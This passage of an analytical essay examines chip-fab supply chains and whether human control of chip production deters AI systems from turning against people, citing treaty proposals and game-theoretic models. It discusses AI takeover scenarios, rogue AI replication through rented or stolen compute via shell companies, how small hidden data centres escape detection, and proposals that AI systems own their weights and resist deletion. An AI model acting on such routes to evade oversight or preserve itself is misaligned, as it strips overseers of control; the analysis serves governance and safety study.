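| Service engineers | Repair and realign the machines | Days to months, depending on what breaks |
| Blank wafers | Carry the chips | Months |
| Photoresists | Record the pattern | Months, because they expire |
| Specialty gases | Etch, deposit and dope the films | Weeks to months |
| Cleaning chemicals and slurries | Clean and polish the wafer | Days to weeks |
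| Masks | Hold the pattern for each layer | A long time for an existing chip, but a new design needs a new set |

If it has electricity, the fab can produce some inputs itself, such as nitrogen from air and ultrapure water from ordinary water. Other inputs, such as photoresist and wafers, would each require a separate industry. Photoresist makers need very pure chemicals from other companies, and wafer makers need pure quartz and silicon.

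A plant with low output can run longer on the same stock of materials. A two-week supply of a chemical for a 20,000-wafer fab would last a 1,000-wafer plant about 40 weeks. Low output helps much less with resists, which expire even if unused, and with parts that wear out while a machine is on, even if it is idle.

A lack of spare parts and service would probably be the first thing to stop a small advanced plant. A fab with ten etching machines of one type can take one apart to repair the others and lose only a tenth of its capacity, but a plant with a single machine can't. The maker's engineers also know things that a machine's owner doesn't, such as how to realign the mirrors in a lithography machine or which faults a software setting can correct. AI systems might learn to do this work, but the plant would still need replacement parts.

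An owner that tried to build its own EUV machine would also have to replace much of ASML's supply chain. A 7 nm plant that used only older lithography machines would avoid the hardest part of that work, but it would still need lenses, lasers, pumps and resists that only a few companies make well.

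## Control of chip supply and the balance between humans and AI

AI systems can't keep running indefinitely unless someone replaces their chips, and for now only people can do that. This dependence might give AI systems a reason to stay on good terms with people. The argument goes as follows:

1. AI systems run on chips, and chips eventually fail.
2. People make the chips, and they supply the machines, materials and power that chip plants need.
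3. If AI systems turned against people, people could stop making chips for them.
4. The AI systems would then lose their means of growth and later, as chips failed, their means of survival.
5. AI systems that plan ahead would therefore avoid turning against people.
6. A chip plant outside human control would weaken that reason to cooperate.

People could stop most of the supply fairly easily, because so few companies make the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They think only two or three plants run the 5 nm process used to make most AI chips.

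Halting chip production would reduce the number of AI systems slowly, because most existing chips would probably keep working for at least three more years. Cutting off a data centre's electricity and backup fuel would work much faster, so people who had to stop a hostile AI population quickly would start there.

### Would dependence deter an attack?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals, in which each side can attack or hold back. For people, attacking means shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. For AI systems, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

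| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 for each side | 5,000 for AIs, 0 for humans |
| AIs hold back | 0 for AIs, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 for each side |

Both sides do better in peace than in war, but each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only stable outcome is that both sides attack. The payoff values are arbitrary, and only their ranking matters.

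A chip shortage could change this outcome. Suppose that losing their chip supply would lower the AI systems' payoff by 1,500 whenever they attacked, because their hardware would gradually fail even if they won. If people attacked, the AI systems would get a payoff of −500 by fighting back and 0 by holding back. People attack in this model whatever the AI systems do, so the AI systems would not fight back.

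Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AI systems would add little deterrence, because the systems already expect people to shut them down or retrain them. The threat of a chip shortage is different because a shortage would hurt AI systems even if they won a conflict with humans.

The deterrent may still fail. It wouldn't work on AI systems that care mainly about the next few months, because their existing chips would last that long. It also works only if the AI systems being deterred would have received the new chips, and most chips made next year will probably run newer models. So a current model that wanted to protect its own goals would lose little if production stopped, and might even gain, because its replacement would have less hardware to run on.

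### Taking control while people still make the chips

AI systems that killed everyone before they could make their own chips would eventually die out too, so Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for human extinction. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still needing people for important physical work. They could also manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure they lacked, perhaps in secret.

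The most serious problem for the dependence argument is that AI systems that won a conflict with humans might force people to keep the fabs running. A chip shortage reduces the value of winning only if the winners can't do this. Occupying armies have often kept factories going with the workers they found there, and AI systems in control of governments or food supplies might do the same.

They would find this harder if they needed more people. Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many they would need, and Lee's higher estimate is more reassuring. Millions of workers around the world would have many chances to refuse or sabotage the work, while a few thousand would be much easier to watch.

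AI systems also wouldn't need new chips to try to take control. By Epoch AI's method, the chips operating at the end of 2025 could do the work of about 230 million people, if models were able to do those jobs. A struggle for control would probably be over long before a shortage of replacement chips mattered.

Dependence therefore seems to protect people better against extinction than against losing control. Even the protection against extinction could fail, for example if AI systems overestimated how well they could manage without people.

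### Getting computing power without a fab

AI systems that tried to get more hardware than their developers gave them would have easier options than building a chip plant. They could rent chips with money they had earned or stolen, persuade someone to provide them, or break into other people's data centres. METR has studied a scenario of this kind, "rogue replication", in which AI systems escape their developers' control and run more and more copies of themselves.

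Renting 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour costs about $17.5 million a year. At Epoch AI's central estimate, those chips could run about 15,000 digital workers, so each would have to earn only about $1,200 a year to cover the rent. At the low end of its range, each would have to earn about $21,000. Either amount seems achievable for AI systems that could do skilled remote work and find customers.

AI systems that rent computing power might need a human or a shell company to sign the contract. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and lists only two that would make providers of computing power check who their customers are. A provider that discovered the real customer could cut it off at once, which is a weakness of rented hardware.

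Renting and theft move chips from one user to another without adding to the world's total. They make it harder to keep hardware away from a particular group of AI systems, but those systems still depend on the chip industry, because stolen chips wear out and have to be replaced.

### What one small plant would change

With their own chip plant, AI systems could add chips without anyone's permission. The hypothetical plant in the last section could keep about 1.7 million H100-class chips running, enough for roughly 25 million digital workers. Without such a plant, a complete cut-off of chip supplies would eventually reduce the number of digital workers to zero.

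The plant could strengthen the AI systems' bargaining position even if nobody tried to cut off their chip supply. Without a supply of their own, they might accept almost any terms that kept new chips coming, whereas the plant would let them turn down any offer that left them with fewer than 1.7 million working chips.

All this assumes the plant would keep running during a cut-off, but it would probably run out of spare parts or materials long before most of the chips already in use failed.

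A stockpile of spare chips might serve the AI systems nearly as well. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the $3 billion that Musk expects Tesla's research line to cost would buy about 96,000 H100s. The imaginary plant would take about three and a half months to make that many dies, and each die would still need memory and packaging. The owner could also spread the stockpile over many buildings.

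A fab also can't move, and an attacker could stop a small one by cutting its power or damaging a single machine.

The plant's output would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so the 336,000 chips the plant makes each year would need another 336 megawatts of data centre capacity.

### Who runs the plant

A chip plant run only by AI systems would be easy to recognise as a threat. Suppliers and governments would have reason to refuse to deal with it, and no court or army would protect it. It would also need machines that could do every job, a milestone that comes late even in Cotra's forecast.

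A plant owned by a company or a state but reliant on AI would be in a much stronger position. It would have supply contracts and legal protection, and attacking it might start a war. People could still control it, since the staff could refuse an order and the owner could shut it down.

Control of chip supply could shift from humans to AI systems without anyone deciding to hand it over, as AI takes over more of the work. If AI systems schedule production, order parts and decide which data centre gets the chips, the plant's owner might not notice if some chips went to the wrong place, and might be unable to run the plant after switching the AI systems off.

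Such a plant could also change the balance of power between people. An owner with its own chips and AI workers would need the cooperation of fewer employees and suppliers. Terafab may be an early test of how much independence this gives an owner.

For a regulator, then, legal ownership matters less than who can stop the plant and who decides where its chips go.

### Tracking chips from the fab

The most detailed plan for controlling supply is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Their treaty would stop work towards such systems, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

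Inspectors would track AI chips from the fabrication of the processor dies and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a registered data centre. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in such a data centre within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The imaginary plant makes 16 chips every 25 minutes. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors couldn't monitor a plant properly, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

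The treaty would be stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other as long as inspectors tracked the sale. Selling the equipment would need the consent of the whole executive council, which would start with just the United States and China. The treaty would normally forbid sales of chips or equipment to countries outside it.

Chips add to a country's computing power for only a few years, while the equipment that makes them can keep working for many more. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. Chips may last longer than Scher and colleagues assume, but the difference between chips and equipment is still large. Even the hypothetical plant would make 3.4 million chips over ten years.

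The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Even if a fifth of the stock failed each year, replacing those chips would take less than a third of what the industry sold in 2025.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), lists the tools governments would need and rates how ready each one is. The ratings for chip manufacturing are preliminary.

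| Measure | How it would work | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch for new fabs | Monitor industrial construction | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials | Control access to EUV machines, wafers and other inputs | Medium |
| Inspect fabs | Check the number of chips or whether their designs are authorised | Medium |
| Shut fabs down verifiably | Confirm with satellite images and electricity data | High |
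| Check control features in new chips | Confirm that each chip has the required hardware for monitoring or limiting its use | Low |

"High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype. The ratings don't account for politics, which is probably harder. For example, engineers know how to shut down a fab, but no government has yet agreed to do so for this reason.

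Barnett and colleagues also describe a *chip production moratorium*, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Rival countries could check each other's compliance fairly easily, because fabs are large and a stopped fab uses far less power. As a last resort, a country might impose the pause on others, since fabs are fragile.

They think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without limits on existing chips or research. This seems too optimistic if algorithms keep improving. The later treaty paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. Progress would probably slow without new hardware for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for the delay to last decades. The treaty paper argues that limiting only hardware would still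 allow AI to improve through better algorithms, and its draft treaty restricts research as well.

### Hidden data centres and hidden fabs

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of such a treaty would fail first if dangerous AI needed less and less computing power. They concluded that inspectors would lose track of hidden computing sites before hidden fabs became a problem.

At present, nobody could secretly build a fab that makes leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If breaking the treaty came to require much less computing power, a simpler fab might be enough, and someone might manage to hide it. But the computing site needed to break the treaty would be even smaller and harder to find.

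The table shows how the outward signs of a computing site disappear as it gets smaller. The last column uses Epoch AI's central ratio of about 15 digital workers per H100e.

| Size of site | Power | What someone might see from outside | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for such a small building | 150,000 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 15,000 |
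| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1,500 |

Electricity records don't help much with smaller sites. There are between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as the smallest site in the table.

The evidence for 10,000 H100e as the limit of detection is fairly weak, because it comes from one analysis of satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But someone who disguised a site might be able to hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

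Epoch AI traced the ownership of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e produced to particular companies. Much of the rest probably belongs to known smaller companies or to Chinese owners, which leaves a rough upper limit of perhaps a million unaccounted for. Running them all in one place would take about a gigawatt of power, so many small sites are a more realistic worry.

If inspectors tracked every new chip from the fab, hidden sites could no longer grow, and governments would have to search for them only once, at the start. An untracked fab would undermine this because it could keep supplying hidden sites with chips. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment.

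### What control would cost

Whoever decides which plants may run and where their chips may go would have great power. The draft treaty gives much of that power to two governments. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse its monitoring of data centres and researchers, but they reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and would give its owners that much power. If it is decades away, people would live with the burdens of monitoring for a long time without gaining much safety.

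A cap on chip production would make AI services scarcer and probably more expensive for ordinary users, and it could delay medical and scientific work that depends on them. The treaty is meant to reduce these losses by letting people keep using existing models, and its limit of 16 H100s would affect few hobbyists. Phones and laptops could become cheaper after a while, because memory makers could switch wafers back to ordinary memory. But those makers would also lose their best customers, and might cancel new plants that would otherwise ease the memory shortage.

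Competition between countries makes any limit hard to keep. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The council's rules would also give the United States and China each a veto over sales of fab equipment to the other, which neither is likely to accept easily.

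Restrictions can also lead to the independent plants they are meant to prevent, as Huawei's separate manufacturing chain shows. A country that expects others to cut off its chip supply has more reason to build its own plants, even inefficient ones, and less reason to let inspectors in.

The benefits and risks of concentrated supply are clearest in Taiwan. Inspectors could cover most of the world's leading AI chips by watching a few sites there, but a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could halt production at the same sites. People would then lose their supply without having chosen to, and a government that controlled the island would gain great influence over everyone else's AI. Building more plants in Arizona, Texas and Japan reduces this danger but gives inspectors more places to visit. That seems worthwhile, since they would still have only dozens of advanced fabs to watch.

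### Trade as an alternative to control

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can, so that the systems have something to lose. Their argument is practical and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

A simpler idea is to protect AI systems from deletion or forced changes to their goals. In the earlier game, if people attacked an AI that held back, this protection could leave the AI with 1,500 instead of nothing, and the people with 3,500. The AI would then rather hold back than fight, since fighting gets it only 1,000.

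But this solution fails if the numbers change slightly. If the successful attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AI systems would also have little reason to trust the promise, since people might break it whenever that became profitable.

Trade between humans and AIs benefits both sides. People might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes and receive a cure for a cancer in return. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. Many small deals make peace more valuable, because an attack would end all future trade.

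With the payoffs in the earlier table, trade would have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000 for each side to make peace stable. War would still be a stable outcome too, because a side that held back alone would get nothing. Each side would therefore need a reason to expect the other to keep the peace.

The proposal also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still sell their labor even if AI systems became better at every job, as long as chips were scarce. Suppose an AI needs ten hours of chip time to make a repair with a robot, and a technician will do the repair in exchange for something the AI can produce in two hours of chip time. The AI saves eight hours by hiring the technician.

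If AI systems are short of energy instead, people become competitors, because they need energy to live. An AI that could do the repair with less energy than a person uses would have no reason to hire a person, and might prefer to take the energy people use. Making chips plentiful could therefore weaken the case for peace. One small chip plant would have little effect, but by the earlier estimates, electricity could become a tighter limit than chips by the end of the decade anyway.

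The case for trade is also incomplete when chips are scarce. People don't need AI chips to survive, but they own nearly all of them, so AI systems short of chips would have a motive to seize them as well as to trade for them.

### Whether AI systems should own hardware

If AI systems had a right to own property, it could include chips, and perhaps eventually a chip plant. Salib and Goldstein don't think AI systems should have a right to copy themselves, because they could quickly outnumber humans and upset the balance that makes trade attractive. Salib and Goldstein also oppose a right to self-improvement and broad privacy rights. An AI with its own data centre could copy and improve itself in private unless someone checked what it was running, so AI systems that owned chips would have to be subject to inspections.

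*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. They could never lose this right, much as people can't lose their right to bodily integrity. The amount of hardware might be small, since two B300 chips could hold Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights with a little room to spare. But every copy might claim the same right. Because chips fail, the right would also have to include a continuing supply of replacements.

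Such a right could also make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that human rights often conflict, and that courts have long experience balancing them. On that view, an AI could have a right to its chips and still lose the use of them after a fair procedure. The procedure would have to be fast, because an AI could do a lot of damage while waiting for a hearing.

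A possible compromise is to let AI systems rent or own a limited amount of computing power, while people keep the fabs and the equipment in them. This follows the draft treaty's distinction between chips and the means of making them. AI systems would have property that a court could take away, and they would still need people to supply replacement chips.

AI systems would have to trust future governments to keep selling them chips. Owning a fabrication plant would make their supply more secure, but it would also reduce their need to cooperate with people.
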